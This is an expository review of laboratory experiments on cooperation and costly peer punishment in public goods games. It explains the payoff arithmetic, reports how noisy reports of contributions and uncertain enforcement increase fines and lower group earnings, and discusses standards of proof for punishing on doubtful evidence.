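# Experimental evidence on cooperation and punishment in noisy multi-player games

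## The games, the penalties and the kinds of noise

Economists study cooperation in the laboratory with public goods games. Each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund, which pays out to everybody, including members who put in nothing. If the players can also pay to fine one another, contributions usually go up. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which everyone sees exactly what everyone else gave. When players see each other's contributions with error, punishment can make the group poorer. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), gave players reports of each other's contributions that were right only half the time, and groups that could punish ended up poorer than groups that could not. Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012), misreported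 only one contribution in ten and also found lower average earnings with an ordinary penalty than with none.

### The game and its arithmetic

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the game in a form that later experiments have kept. Each of *n* players has an endowment *y*. Player *i* contributes an amount *gᵢ* between zero and *y*, and all players choose at the same time. If *G* is the sum of all contributions, then

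earnings of player *i* = *y* − *gᵢ* + *a* × *G*

The marginal per-capita return, *a*, is the amount each player receives for every unit that anyone contributes. It must be below 1 so that contributing loses the contributor money, and *n* × *a* must be above 1 so that contributing makes the group money.

A common version has four players, an endowment of 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each token contributed to the fund returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 on it, but the four players together receive 1.6. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the other three with 24 each.

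If players may only give everything or nothing, the game becomes an *n*-player prisoner's dilemma. With the same numbers, one player's earnings are:

| How many of the other three contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

A player who keeps the money earns 12 more than by contributing it, whatever the others do. But each of the four players earns 32 when everyone contributes and only 20 when nobody does. The all-or-nothing form is useful for studying noise because a report of a yes-or-no choice can only be right or wrong, whereas a report of a contribution between 0 and 20 can be wrong by different amounts. Ambrus and Greiner chose it for this reason, so that their subjects would understand how the errors arose.

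### Paying to punish

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round. Having seen the contributions, any player may pay to reduce another player's earnings. In the usual technology one punishment point costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so that

net earnings = earnings from the first stage − points given − 3 × points received

In the four-player example, contributors who want to wipe out a free-rider's advantage of 12 need to assign four points between them. That costs them 4 and the free-rider 12, so the group loses 16. If the free-rider contributes the full 20 from then on, the group gains 12 a round, because the fund pays out 32 for the 20 that go in. The group therefore takes two rounds to recover the loss. Fining someone who was already contributing also destroys 16, but there is no later gain from reform to offset it.

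Players who care only about their own money, and who know that the others are the same, should neither contribute nor punish if they know when the game ends. In the last round, a fine costs the punisher money and can no longer influence anybody, so nobody punishes. Without a credible threat of punishment, nobody contributes either. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can change this, so the same reasoning applies to that round and to every earlier one. Grechenig and colleagues add that punishing is itself a public good, because the whole group benefits when a free-rider reforms but only the punisher pays.

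This argument needs a known last round. In an indefinitely repeated game, each round leads to another with some continuation probability, which represents how much the future matters, and even selfish players can sustain cooperation without fines. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and nobody contributes after that. A player who keeps the 20 gains 12 now (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). Contributing is the better choice if the player expects at least one more round on average, which requires a continuation probability of at least one half. But if players can misread each other, a single mistake ends cooperation for good under this rule. Tit-for-tat, the two-player rule of copying the other side's last move, has a milder form of the same weakness.

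Most experiments on punishment announce a fixed number of rounds. Ambrus and Greiner write that experimenters often assert that play in a long fixed game, except in the last few rounds, resembles play in an indefinite game with a high continuation probability, but say they know of no formal test of this claim. The lack of a known test matters to anyone applying the results to a relationship with no set end.

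### What punishment does when everyone can see

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment so that selfish players would have no reason to punish. Their subjects, 112 students in Zurich, played in groups of four with the same endowment and return as in the example above, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Instead of the one-to-three penalty, each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from the first stage. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, rising to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together throughout, and the experimenters reshuffled the others every round. The screen listed the other players' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a reputation.

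In the groups that stayed together, average contributions were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the final round the gap had widened, with averages of 3.2 and 18.2. In the reshuffled groups, the overall averages were 3.7 and 11.5. Players mostly fined those who gave less than the rest, and the fines were heavier the further someone fell below the average. In the stable groups, 89 percent of the players fined for giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round.

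The working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999), suggests why the option to fine matters so much even when many people are willing to contribute. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop if others don't. Without fines, they can respond to a free-rider only by withholding their own contributions, which also hurts everyone who is still giving, so a few selfish players can reduce contributions across the whole group. Fines let conditional cooperators target the free-rider instead.

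Subjects fined some players even though everyone could see that those players had contributed more than the average. When asked afterwards, subjects gave motives that included revenge and a wish to come out ahead of the others. Researchers call it antisocial punishment when players fine someone who gave at least as much as they did, or at least as much as the group average. Because this happens even under perfect observation, an experiment on noise needs a control group with perfect observation to determine how many of the fines on contributors come from the noise.

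Fehr and Gächter found that the punishment option lowered group earnings in the early rounds, even though it raised contributions. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more in the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more only in the last two rounds. In their 2002 follow-up, which used the one-to-three penalty, no two players met more than once. Contributions again rose with punishment and fell without it, but Ambrus and Greiner count that study among several short experiments in which the costs of punishing tended to exceed the gains.

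Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, asked whether those experiments had stopped too early. They put 207 people into groups of three, with an endowment of 20, a return of 0.5 and the one-to-three penalty, and told each group it would stay together for either 10 or 50 rounds. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, reports that over 10 rounds, players who could punish contributed about 3.6 tokens more than players who could not, but earned 4.7 tokens less per round, and that over 50 rounds they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more.

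Yong writes that in the first ten rounds of the long games, players contributed more and imposed smaller fines than players in the short games did. In Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter's explanation is that free-riders learn that punishers are present, after which the threat deters them and punishment is rarely needed. The university's release, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), concludes that monitoring and sanctions suit people who work together often or for a long time.

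The 2008 result is good but has limits. Earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when fines could no longer change anything. When Ambrus and Greiner ran a 50-round game with accurate information and all-or-nothing contributions, the ordinary penalty raised earnings by less than one token a round, a difference that chance could easily explain. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) also point out that players in the 2008 experiment had one anonymous chance to punish per round, while evolutionary models suggest that peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, when people have more ways to punish.

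The same experiment also shows why contributions and net earnings should be reported separately. With three players and a return of 0.5, each player gains half a token when everyone contributes one more. The additional 3.6 tokens in the short games should therefore have made each player about 1.8 tokens richer. Players were instead 4.7 tokens poorer, so fines and the cost of imposing them must have taken roughly 6.5 tokens per player per round. The same calculation for the long games gives a gain of 4.8 tokens from contributions and a loss of a little under 2 from fines. A reader who saw only contributions would have called both cases a success, because contributions rose in both. Net earnings measure whether the group was better off, because they subtract what each player spent on punishing and lost to punishment. Contributions are still worth knowing because they show whether low net earnings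 come from people who will not cooperate or from people who cooperate and fine each other anyway.

### Where the noise comes in

Observation noise is error in the information that players receive about each other's actions. It does not change the actions or the payoffs. Players who know their own first-stage earnings can work out the total in the fund, so experimenters must be careful about what else they let players learn. Ambrus and Greiner hid earnings until the end of the experiment, while Grechenig and colleagues showed them at the end of each round, after players had decided whether to punish.

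Under implementation noise, a player may choose to cooperate but have the game carry out a defection, or the reverse. The other players see the actual move and bear any loss from it, but they don't know whether it was intended. A player fined for defecting did fail to contribute, though perhaps unintentionally, whereas under observation noise the fined player may have contributed.

Noise can also affect payoffs, endowments or the punishments themselves. Ambrus and Greiner report that when Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) made the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma noisy, players learned to cooperate much less well, although they could see each other's past moves perfectly. They also cite two experiments from 2010, by Bornstein and Weisel and by Patel and colleagues, in which punishment did less good when players saw contributions but were unsure how much the others had to give. This makes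 sense, since a contribution of 5 tokens is generous from someone who has 6 but mean from someone who has 20. In an experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), players saw contributions perfectly but punishments with error, and they punished each other more.

It also matters who sees the error. Ambrus and Greiner used a public record, which is the same for all players, so a misreported player can know what the others saw. Grechenig and colleagues used private signals, with a separate report drawn for each observer. One player may then see a contribution of 10 as 3 and fine it, while another sees the 10 and does not know why it was fined. In both experiments players were anonymous from one round to the next, so nobody could average out the errors over several reports on the same person.

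Noise can also produce two kinds of error: false accusations, which show a contributor as a non-contributor, and missed defections, which do the reverse. Grechenig and colleagues relate these to the legal distinction between convicting the innocent and letting the guilty go, and to William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Their signals could err either way. In the game of Ambrus and Greiner, only false accusations could occur: a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as none, and the record always showed non-contributors correctly. The reliability of a record of no contribution in such a game depends on how many players contribute. About 9 percent of these records belong to contributors if half the players contribute, and 47 percent if nine in ten do.

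Both errors weaken a penalty, because deterrence depends on the difference between the fine a player expects for keeping the money and the fine they expect for contributing. A group that has already learned to cooperate has no defections to miss, but it still loses tokens to false accusations in every round. In the four-player example, with one contribution in ten misreported and no other errors, a fine of about 13 for every bad record is enough to make contributing worthwhile. If everyone then contributed, mistaken fines and the price of imposing them would take only a little under 2 tokens per player per round out of the 12 that cooperation brings. Players who responded only to expected earnings, and who could count on someone to impose the fines, would still do far better with punishment than without it. But with the same error rate and the ordinary one-to-three penalty, the groups in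 the laboratory did worse.

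## What noise does to punishment among peers

In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, subjects fined more often as their information got worse. The researchers had expected them to fine less, for fear of punishing the wrong person. Ambrus and Greiner also found more punishment under noise, and the extra fines persisted as players gained experience over 50 rounds.

### Ten rounds with unreliable private reports

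Grechenig and colleagues ran their experiment with 192 subjects, most of them undergraduates in Bonn, who played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. The endowment, the return and the one-to-three penalty were the same as in the four-player example above. Every player also received 10 extra tokens a round, to spend on punishment or keep. Without these tokens, players with bad information would also have been less sure how much they could afford to spend. Each member of a group that neither contributed nor punished would earn 30 tokens a round, and each member of a group that contributed everything and punished nobody would earn 42.

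After contributing, each player saw a report of what each of the other three had contributed. Depending on the condition, each report was accurate always, nine times in ten, or half the time. When a report was inaccurate, the computer showed a random wrong number between 0 and 20. Players knew the odds. Another set of groups had reports that were accurate half the time and could not punish. For accurate reports without punishment, the experimenters used Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's (2008) results from the same game in the same laboratory.

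| Accuracy of reports | Punishment | Opportunities used to punish | Points per opportunity | Average contribution | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | 12.8% | 0.28 | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | yes | 17.5% | 0.36 | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | yes | 25.2% | 0.46 | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 100% | no | – | – | 9.2 | 35.5 |
| 50% | no | – | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

An opportunity here is one player's decision about one other player in one round. Net earnings can be calculated from the other columns as 30 tokens, plus 0.6 for every token contributed, minus 12 times the points per opportunity. The multiplier is 12 because three others can fine each player and each point destroys 4 tokens. This formula matches the averages that Grechenig and colleagues report to within a tenth of a token. The two figures of 35.5 come from the formula, because the paper gives them only as shares of the possible gain.

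Players punished twice as often when reports were accurate half the time as when they were always accurate, but the typical fine was only slightly smaller, at 1.8 points instead of 2.2. The 90 percent condition fell in between, but with twelve groups per condition, the experiment was too small to distinguish its punishment rate from either of the others.

The fines also became less selective. With accurate reports, fines rose steeply as the reported contribution fell further below the punisher's own. In a regression, this slope was more than a quarter flatter at 90 percent accuracy and two-thirds flatter at 50 percent. At 50 percent, players fined apparent free-riders less than they did with accurate reports, and fined small shortfalls much more. Ordinary antisocial punishment probably accounts for little of this, since it was rare among students in Bonn in earlier experiments.

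Reports that were wrong one time in ten did not noticeably lower contributions, which averaged 16.4 instead of 16.8. When reports were right only half the time, contributions fell to 11.3, which is not reliably above the 8.8 that groups gave without punishment (p = 0.133, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight). The drop came from how players used fines, not from inaccurate reports alone, which made almost no difference in groups without a punishment stage.

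When reports were accurate only half the time, each player earned about 5.5 fewer tokens a round than with fully accurate reports. Lower contributions accounted for 3.3 of those tokens and additional punishment for 2.2. When reports were 90 percent accurate, groups kept cooperating, but each player still earned about 1.2 fewer tokens a round, almost entirely because of additional punishment.

Participants with noisy reports also kept paying to fine one another. Grechenig and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain from cooperation that groups achieved, with 0 percent for a group that does nothing and 100 percent for full contributions without fines. Groups with accurate reports and punishment rose from 42 percent in the first five rounds to 69 percent in the last five, the usual pattern in which early fines lead to higher earnings later. With 90 percent accuracy, the share went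 from 48 to 44 percent, and with 50 percent accuracy, from 12 to 8 percent. The second-half difference between accurate and 90 percent accurate reports is only suggestive (p = 0.072), and five late rounds are too few to tell whether the fines would eventually have tapered off.

### Fifty rounds with a public record

Ambrus and Greiner ran a longer game, with 50 rounds. Their 339 subjects, students at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, played in groups of three. Each round, they received 20 tokens and contributed either all or none of them, with a return of 0.5. In half the conditions everyone saw the true choices, and in the others everyone saw the public record, in which each contribution had a one-in-ten chance of appearing as no contribution.

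They combined each kind of information with three levels of punishment. Some groups could not punish at all. Under regular punishment, which used the one-to-three penalty, a player could give up to five points to each of the other two, although fines could not take more than the target had earned in that round. Under strong punishment each point took 6 tokens, with no such limit, so a player could end a round with a loss. The averages per player and round were:

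| Information | Punishment | Contribution | Punishment points | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | none | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate | regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| Noisy | none | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| Noisy | regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| Noisy | strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

Regular punishment under noise left players with 19.10 tokens a round. They would have had 20 if nobody had ever contributed or punished.

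A short formula shows where the money went. If *c* is the average contribution, *p* the average number of punishment points a player receives and *k* the damage per point, then

net earnings = 20 + *c*/2 − (1 + *k*) × *p*

The middle term is *c*/2 because the fund pays out one and a half tokens for each token that goes in. The last term combines the 1 token the punisher spends on each point with the *k* tokens the target loses, because players in a group assign, on average, as many points as they receive. The formula matches every row of the table to within about a tenth of a token. The discrepancies arise under regular punishment, where the limit on fines sometimes reduced the targets' losses.

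Under regular punishment, noise reduced net earnings by about 4.6 tokens, from 23.66 to 19.10. Contributions were 2.8 tokens lower, which accounts for 1.4 tokens of the loss. Each player also received 0.81 more punishment points, at 4 tokens a point, which accounts for the other 3.2. Under strong punishment, noise reduced net earnings by only about 2 tokens, 0.8 through lower contributions and 1.2 through fines. Without punishment, it reduced them by 0.8 tokens, a difference well within the range of chance.

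Ambrus and Greiner treated each group as a single observation when testing these differences, because members of a group influence one another. Under regular punishment, noise significantly reduced earnings (p = 0.024) and increased punishment (p = 0.001), but the fall in contributions was not significant (p = 0.144). As in Bonn, a one-in-ten error rate had a clearer effect on how much groups spent on punishing each other than on how much they contributed.

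The pattern persisted over time. Under regular punishment and noise, net earnings settled after the early rounds and did not clearly change from rounds 11–30 to rounds 31–50, while contributions drifted down. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that a longer game would probably have ended the same way. By contrast, Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found that when players could see each other's contributions accurately, 50 rounds were enough for the gains from punishment to exceed its costs.

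The same error rate cost about 1.2 tokens in Bonn and 4.6 in Sydney, and several differences in design could explain the gap. In Bonn each observer's report went wrong independently, so all three of the others would misread the same contributor only about once in a thousand times. In Sydney both of the others always saw the same false record. A wrong report in Bonn was also a random number, which might still show a decent contribution or even one that was too high, whereas every error in Sydney showed a contributor as having given nothing. The Bonn groups also played only ten rounds, fewer than the Sydney groups. Nobody has varied these features one at a time between the two designs, so the experiments cannot show which matters most.

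### Why the middling penalty did worst

When players could see accurately, heavier penalties were simply better. Average earnings rose from none to regular to strong punishment, in line with earlier experiments that had varied the damage per point. With noise, average earnings fell from 22.02 to 19.10 and then rose to 23.48. Ambrus and Greiner call this a U-shaped relationship between the severity of punishment and welfare. Comparing each condition with the groups that had the same information but no punishment shows how the U comes about:

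| Information | Punishment | Gain from higher contributions | Cost of punishment | Change in net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | regular | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.9 |
| Accurate | strong | 6.0 | 3.4 | +2.7 |
| Noisy | regular | 2.8 | 5.8 | −2.9 |
| Noisy | strong | 6.0 | 4.6 | +1.5 |

Under noise, regular punishment produced fewer than half as many additional contributions as strong punishment. It also cost the group more overall, even though each fine destroyed less money, because public records of no contribution were much more common. About 80 percent of choices were contributions under strong punishment, against 48 percent under regular punishment. Including false records, about 28 percent of all records showed no contribution under strong punishment and 57 percent under regular. Each such record drew an average of 1.7 points under strong punishment, which cost the group nearly 12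 tokens, and 2.2 points under regular punishment, which cost it about 9.

They probably had so many non-contributors to fine because the fines were too small. A player who contributes 20 tokens gets 10 back, so keeping the 20 gains the player 10 tokens a round. With one contribution in ten misrecorded, a bad record has to cost about 11 tokens more than a good one before fines alone make contributing worthwhile. The actual difference was at most 5.5 tokens under regular punishment and about 8.4 under strong. These averages probably understate the threat in groups that were trying to enforce cooperation, because they include groups that had given up and were full of free-riders. Contributing also encourages others to keep contributing, so the fines do not have to cover the whole 10 tokens. Still, strong punishment came much closer to the required amount.

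Players with the regular penalty could have imposed an adequate fine, since four points would have taken 12 tokens and the two other members had ten points between them. They seem to have chosen how many points to assign with little attention to the damage. Under noise, the number of points players gave for a bad record did not differ reliably between the two penalties (p = 0.827), so doubling the damage per point led to heavier fines. Players with good records received no more points under strong punishment than under regular punishment, so the heavier penalty also widened the gap between how the group treated contributors and free-riders.

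The evidence is stronger for the rising side of the U than for the falling side. Under noise, groups earned more with strong than with regular punishment, and this difference is significant when each group counts once (p = 0.033). Earnings fell by an average of almost 3 tokens a round from no punishment to regular punishment, but this drop is not significant in the same test (p = 0.319). Ambrus and Greiner also ran a regression on all 16,950 individual decisions, allowing for related decisions within groups. They base their statement that regular punishment significantly lowers earnings on this regression, where the drop is significant at the 5 percent level. The regression compares average earnings and the group-level test compares rankings, so their results can differ if some groups do very badly while others do about as well as groups without punishment. Both use the same 39 groups. The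 loss is best treated as likely and in need of replication. Neither method shows a reliable difference between strong punishment and none, so the experiment offers little reason to expect severe penalties to make a group richer when information is noisy.

The strong penalty also did twice the damage of the regular one and could take money from earlier rounds, whereas the regular penalty could take at most that round's earnings. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Three levels of severity are also very few for estimating how the effect of punishment changes with its severity. A penalty between regular and strong might do better than either, or one milder than regular might do even worse.

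Grechenig and colleagues reached a related conclusion without varying severity. When in doubt, their subjects fined more people but fined each a little less, which worked badly. They argue that a group should impose the full sanction if its information is good enough to act on, and otherwise none. The results from Sydney partly support this advice, because they favour a severe penalty or no penalty over a moderate one. But the quality of the information was the same in all three cases, so the results do not show how good it must be before the severe penalty becomes the better choice.

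### From a false accusation to a group that stops contributing

One plausible explanation for the damage is that a false record leads the others to fine a contributor, who responds by giving less. The others would then fine that player for a real failure to contribute, or stop contributing themselves. This sequence would have many chances to start. In a group of three that cooperates fully, with one contribution in ten misrecorded, at least one false accusation appears in 27 percent of rounds, and the group can expect 15 false accusations over the 50 rounds.

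Under regular punishment and noise, players with a bad record received an average of 2.2 punishment points, while those with a good record received 0.4. The difference was already present in the first round, when nobody could have been retaliating for earlier rounds. Other players cannot distinguish a false record from a true one, so at least some contributors receive the heavier punishment.

In both experiments, fined contributors also cut back. Grechenig and colleagues compared each player's contribution in one round with their contribution in the next. Among players who had given less than the group average, each punishment point was associated with an increase of about 0.7 tokens. Among players who had given the average or more, each point was associated with a decrease of almost 0.5. A typical fine of two points would therefore lead a cooperative player to give about one token less out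 of 20. The size of these reactions did not differ detectably between accurate and noisy reports, so players did not seem to discount a fine because it might have been a mistake, or to resent it more.

In the all-or-nothing game, Ambrus and Greiner estimated how fines affected the chance of contributing in the next round. Each point of a fine raised that chance by about 4 percentage points for someone who had just kept the money and lowered it by about 10 for someone who had just contributed. Strong punishment roughly doubled the increase among non-contributors and reduced the decrease among contributors, which may be another reason it did better. Noise again made no detectable difference to either reaction.

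They then looked separately at contributors with a false record, who reacted much less to a fine than contributors with a correct record. The summed coefficients imply a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in the chance of contributing next time for each punishment point, depending on whether the general effect of being fined is included, compared with about 10 for contributors with a correct record. A false record that drew the average fine would thus reduce that chance by 4 to 9 percentage points. The public record probably explains the milder reaction, since misreported players could see why they had been fined. A false record had no detectable effect of its own on what the player did next, and the evidence for this is unusually clean because the computer chose at random whom to misreport. Fines were not random, and groups that fine contributors may differ from other groups in ways that also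 make their members less willing to give.

Players' reactions to each other could turn these small individual effects into large group ones. Ambrus and Greiner found that a player's choice depended heavily on how much the other two had contributed in the previous round. They estimate that if one member of a fully contributing group stops, each of the others becomes about 25 percentage points less likely to contribute in the next round. They warn that this model is hard to interpret because past contributions and past fines are closely related. But the figure is consistent with other experiments on conditional cooperators, and it is several times the direct effect of a fine that follows a false record. Once a player actually stops contributing, there is a bad record every round, and each one costs the group about 9 tokens under regular punishment.

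The groups behaved much as the chain would predict. With accurate information and regular punishment, most groups settled into a state where everyone contributed or nobody did, and groups that began and ended with full contributions never used punishment. With noise and regular punishment, no group both began and ended with full contributions. Fully contributing groups were rarer in the last ten rounds than with accurate information (p = 0.048), though there was no reliable difference in the first ten. Groups with strong punishment mostly reached full contributions despite the noise, but those that contributed fully from beginning to end still paid a small, steady amount in fines.

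Neither experiment traced a group's collapse to a particular false accusation, however, and an estimate of who received the fines suggests that mistaken fines were only a small part of the cost. If false records of no contribution drew the same fines as true ones, each player under regular punishment and noise received about 1.16 punishment points a round for actually keeping the money, 0.11 because of a false record and 0.18 despite a correct record of contributing. Fines on falsely accused contributors then cost about 0.4 tokens per player per round, out of a total of 5.8. Most of the cost came from fining real free-riders. Free-riding was more common than with accurate information (52 percent of choices instead of 38), and each bad record also drew more points (2.2 instead of 1.3), although Ambrus and Greiner confirmed this second increase only in their regressions, not in the group-level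 test.

If false accusations did most of the harm, they did it indirectly, by creating free-riders whom the group then kept fining. Ambrus and Greiner suggest that noise may also weaken the effect of fines on free-riders. A player who expects to get a bad record occasionally anyway has less reason to start contributing, and a player who knows that the others have doubts may not expect them to keep punishing. Their introduction says that noise did weaken the effect of regular fines on non-contributors, but the corresponding coefficient in their main regression is less than one percentage point per fine and could easily be zero. Grechenig and colleagues found no reliable weakening either. Individual reactions to a fine look much the same with or without noise. The two experiments agree more closely that players fine one another more when their information is unreliable.

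### Hidden means and unreliable penalties

Two of the experiments mentioned earlier hid players' circumstances instead of their contributions. In *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in “Noisy” Social Exchange* (Bornstein and Weisel, 2010), players' endowments varied around an average of 5 units. When everyone could see the endowments, players punished sparingly, yet punishment raised cooperation to about the level found in other experiments. When endowments were private, Bornstein and Weisel report that players still spent about 60 percent as much on punishment, but with a small and arguably negligible effect on cooperation. In *Punishment Cannot Sustain Cooperation in a Public Good Game with Free-Rider Anonymity* (Patel, Cartwright and Van Vugt, 2010), some players had a legitimate reason for not contributing that the others could not observe, so free-riders could pass for them.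 Players punished less, and cooperation broke down.

Uncertainty made people punish less in both of these experiments, but more in Bonn and Sydney. The difference may lie in how easily players can imagine an excuse. They can give the benefit of the doubt to someone who contributes little but might be poor, while a report of zero looks like an offence even to players who know that some reports are wrong. No experiment described here tested this explanation. The groups gained little from the fines in either case.

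Noise can affect how much damage punishment does, as well as what players know about each other's contributions. In *The cost of noise* (2021), players saw contributions correctly, but each unit they spent on punishment did a random amount of damage instead of the usual 3. This random punishment did not sustain cooperation.

Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, kept the damage from a fine fixed but made it uncertain whether the fine would take effect. The 96 subjects played in groups of four for ten rounds, with the usual endowment of 20, return of 0.4 and one-to-three penalty. After players had chosen whom to fine, a draw from a bingo cage decided whether the group's fines took effect, with a probability of 100, 80 or 20 percent depending on the condition. If the fines failed, nobody paid for them and nobody learned of them. Contributions rose over time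 when enforcement was certain, rose almost as much when its probability was 80 percent, and declined when it was 20 percent.

Arithmetic explains much of this. A fine of four points cancels the 12-token gain from free-riding if it is certain to be enforced, and a fine of five points cancels it on average if the chance of enforcement is 80 percent. At 20 percent, the fine would have to be twenty points, or 60 tokens. But fines could not take more than the player had earned in the first stage of that round, which was at most 44 tokens. A one-in-five chance of losing 44 tokens is an expected loss of only 8.8, so at 20 percent enforcement even the largest fine allowed could not make complete free-riding unprofitable within a single round.

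Sousa found that players in the 20 percent condition assigned more points to low contributors than players in the other two conditions, perhaps out of anger at people who had escaped earlier fines. They hardly ever tried to fine anyone who had given more than average. With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of 80 percent enforcement. But it suggests that a group can tolerate a fair number of penalties that fail to take effect, as long as its members can see who deserves them.

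## Punishing on doubtful evidence and paying for better evidence

A careful punisher has to ask how likely it is that a record of no contribution is true. In Ambrus and Greiner's noisy game, where the record misreports one contribution in ten but never misses a free-rider, the answer depends on the share *q* of players who contribute. Free-riders produce true accusations at a rate of 1 − *q* and contributors produce false ones at a rate of 0.1 × *q*, so

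chance that an accusation is true = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + 0.1 × *q*)

Accusations become less reliable as more players contribute. The chance that an accused player really did not contribute falls from 91 percent when half the players contribute to 53 percent when 90 percent do, and to zero when everyone does.

At the contribution rates that Ambrus and Greiner observed under noise, about 8 percent of accusations were false under regular punishment and about 29 percent under strong punishment. These are averages, and the share in a single group can range from nearly zero when members have stopped contributing to 100 percent when everyone contributes.

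A punisher who wants to fine only the guilty has to decide how sure to be before fining someone. Under Blackstone's maxim, taken literally, fining one innocent person is at least as bad as letting ten guilty people go. A punisher who follows this rule should fine only if guilt is at least ten times as likely as innocence, or at least 91 percent likely. If one contribution in ten is misrecorded, this punisher would stop fining once more than half the players contributed.

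If everyone ignored accusations that were probably false, members of a cooperative group could keep their money without fearing a fine, and cooperation would probably slip until accusations became believable again. A punisher who wants to deter free-riding has a reason to act even on an accusation that is probably false, because free-riders still receive bad records far more often than contributors do. Whether fining on weak evidence is a mistake therefore depends on the punisher's goal.

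### When punishers know the odds

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, paired up 144 people in Bonn, most of them students. One member of each pair could take a donation meant for a children's charity, and the other could impose a fine at no personal cost. The punisher saw only whether the donation had disappeared. In some situations this proved that the partner had taken it, while in others an untouched donation had a 50 percent chance of disappearing anyway. In half the sessions, punishers said what they would do for every possible number of takers among the twelve people in the room who could take a donation. They therefore didn't have to guess how many people took donations, whereas players in a public goods game have to estimate how many of the others contribute.

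Nearly all the punishers used this information sensibly. Each of the 36 faced four situations, and in 135 of the 144 sets of answers, a punisher who would fine at one number of takers would also fine at any higher number. Many were willing to act on weak evidence. If three people in twelve take the donation and half of the untouched donations disappear anyway, someone whose donation is missing is only 40 percent likely to be guilty. About 40 percent of punishers would have imposed the smaller of the two possible fines in this case.

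In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) varied the quality of the evidence more finely. Their 504 subjects, also in Bonn, formed groups of three. One player could gain 5 points by taking 10 or 20 from a passive victim, and a bystander could then deduct 10 or 20 points from that player without losing any points of their own. The bystander saw a ball that was black to suggest guilt or white to suggest innocence, and its colour was right with a probability between 60 and 100 percent. Tables in the instructions showed how the chance of guilt depended on this evidence and on the share of people who take. If one person in five takes, for example, a black ball means a 69 percent chance of guilt when the evidence is 90 percent accurate, but only 27 percent when it is 60 percent accurate.

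Bystanders punished in 65 percent of cases after a black ball and in 18 percent after a white one. When the evidence was at least 90 percent accurate, they punished more after black and less after white than they did with less accurate evidence. Bystanders who believed that taking was common punished more, even after a white ball, as they should if they were combining the evidence with their beliefs about how common taking was. They still often erred, letting takers escape punishment 47 percent of the time and punishing players who had taken nothing 22 percent of the time.

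As the evidence got worse, these bystanders became more cautious, whereas Grechenig and colleagues' players fined more often. Several differences could explain this. The bystanders had lost nothing, and they decided for every level of evidence in one sitting, which made the differences in quality hard to miss. Players in the public goods game had a stake in the outcome, paid to impose fines and dealt with only one level of accuracy.

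Both experiments on standards of proof also tested James Andreoni's 1991 theory that people demand better evidence before they impose a heavier sanction, and their results differed. Baumann and Friehe found that doubling the sanction had no significant effect on whether bystanders punished. Feess and colleagues found that tripling the fine made punishers more reluctant, but only if the evidence was doubtful. In the sessions where punishers decided once for each situation, an average of 7.0 out of 12 imposed the smaller fine on doubtful evidence and 3.7 imposed the larger one. When a missing donation proved guilt, the numbers were 10.3 and 10.0. Each of these punishers faced both fines, which may have drawn their attention to the difference, while each of Baumann and Friehe's bystanders saw only one sanction size.

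Would-be violators responded strongly to the quality of the evidence in both experiments. With the smaller fine, an average of 9.3 people out of 12 took the donation when it could also disappear by chance, compared with 2.0 when it could not. They responded less consistently to the severity of the punishment. When the evidence was doubtful, tripling the fine reduced the average number of takers from 9.3 to 5.3. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, the size of the sanction did not deter people, though they took less often if they expected punishment to be likely.

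A heavier fine loses some of its deterrent effect if punishers become reluctant to impose it. Feess and colleagues estimate that tripling the fine would have reduced taking by 22 percentage points if punishers had not changed their behaviour, but that their reluctance cut the reduction to 7 points. The direction is plausible, but the sizes are uncertain because the estimates come from potential takers who answered for every possible number of punishers. Only about 34 percent of them took the donation in a situation where 78 percent of people making a single decision did. The public goods players in Sydney showed no clear reluctance, since they assigned about as many points for a bad record when each point did twice the damage.

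### Paying for better reports

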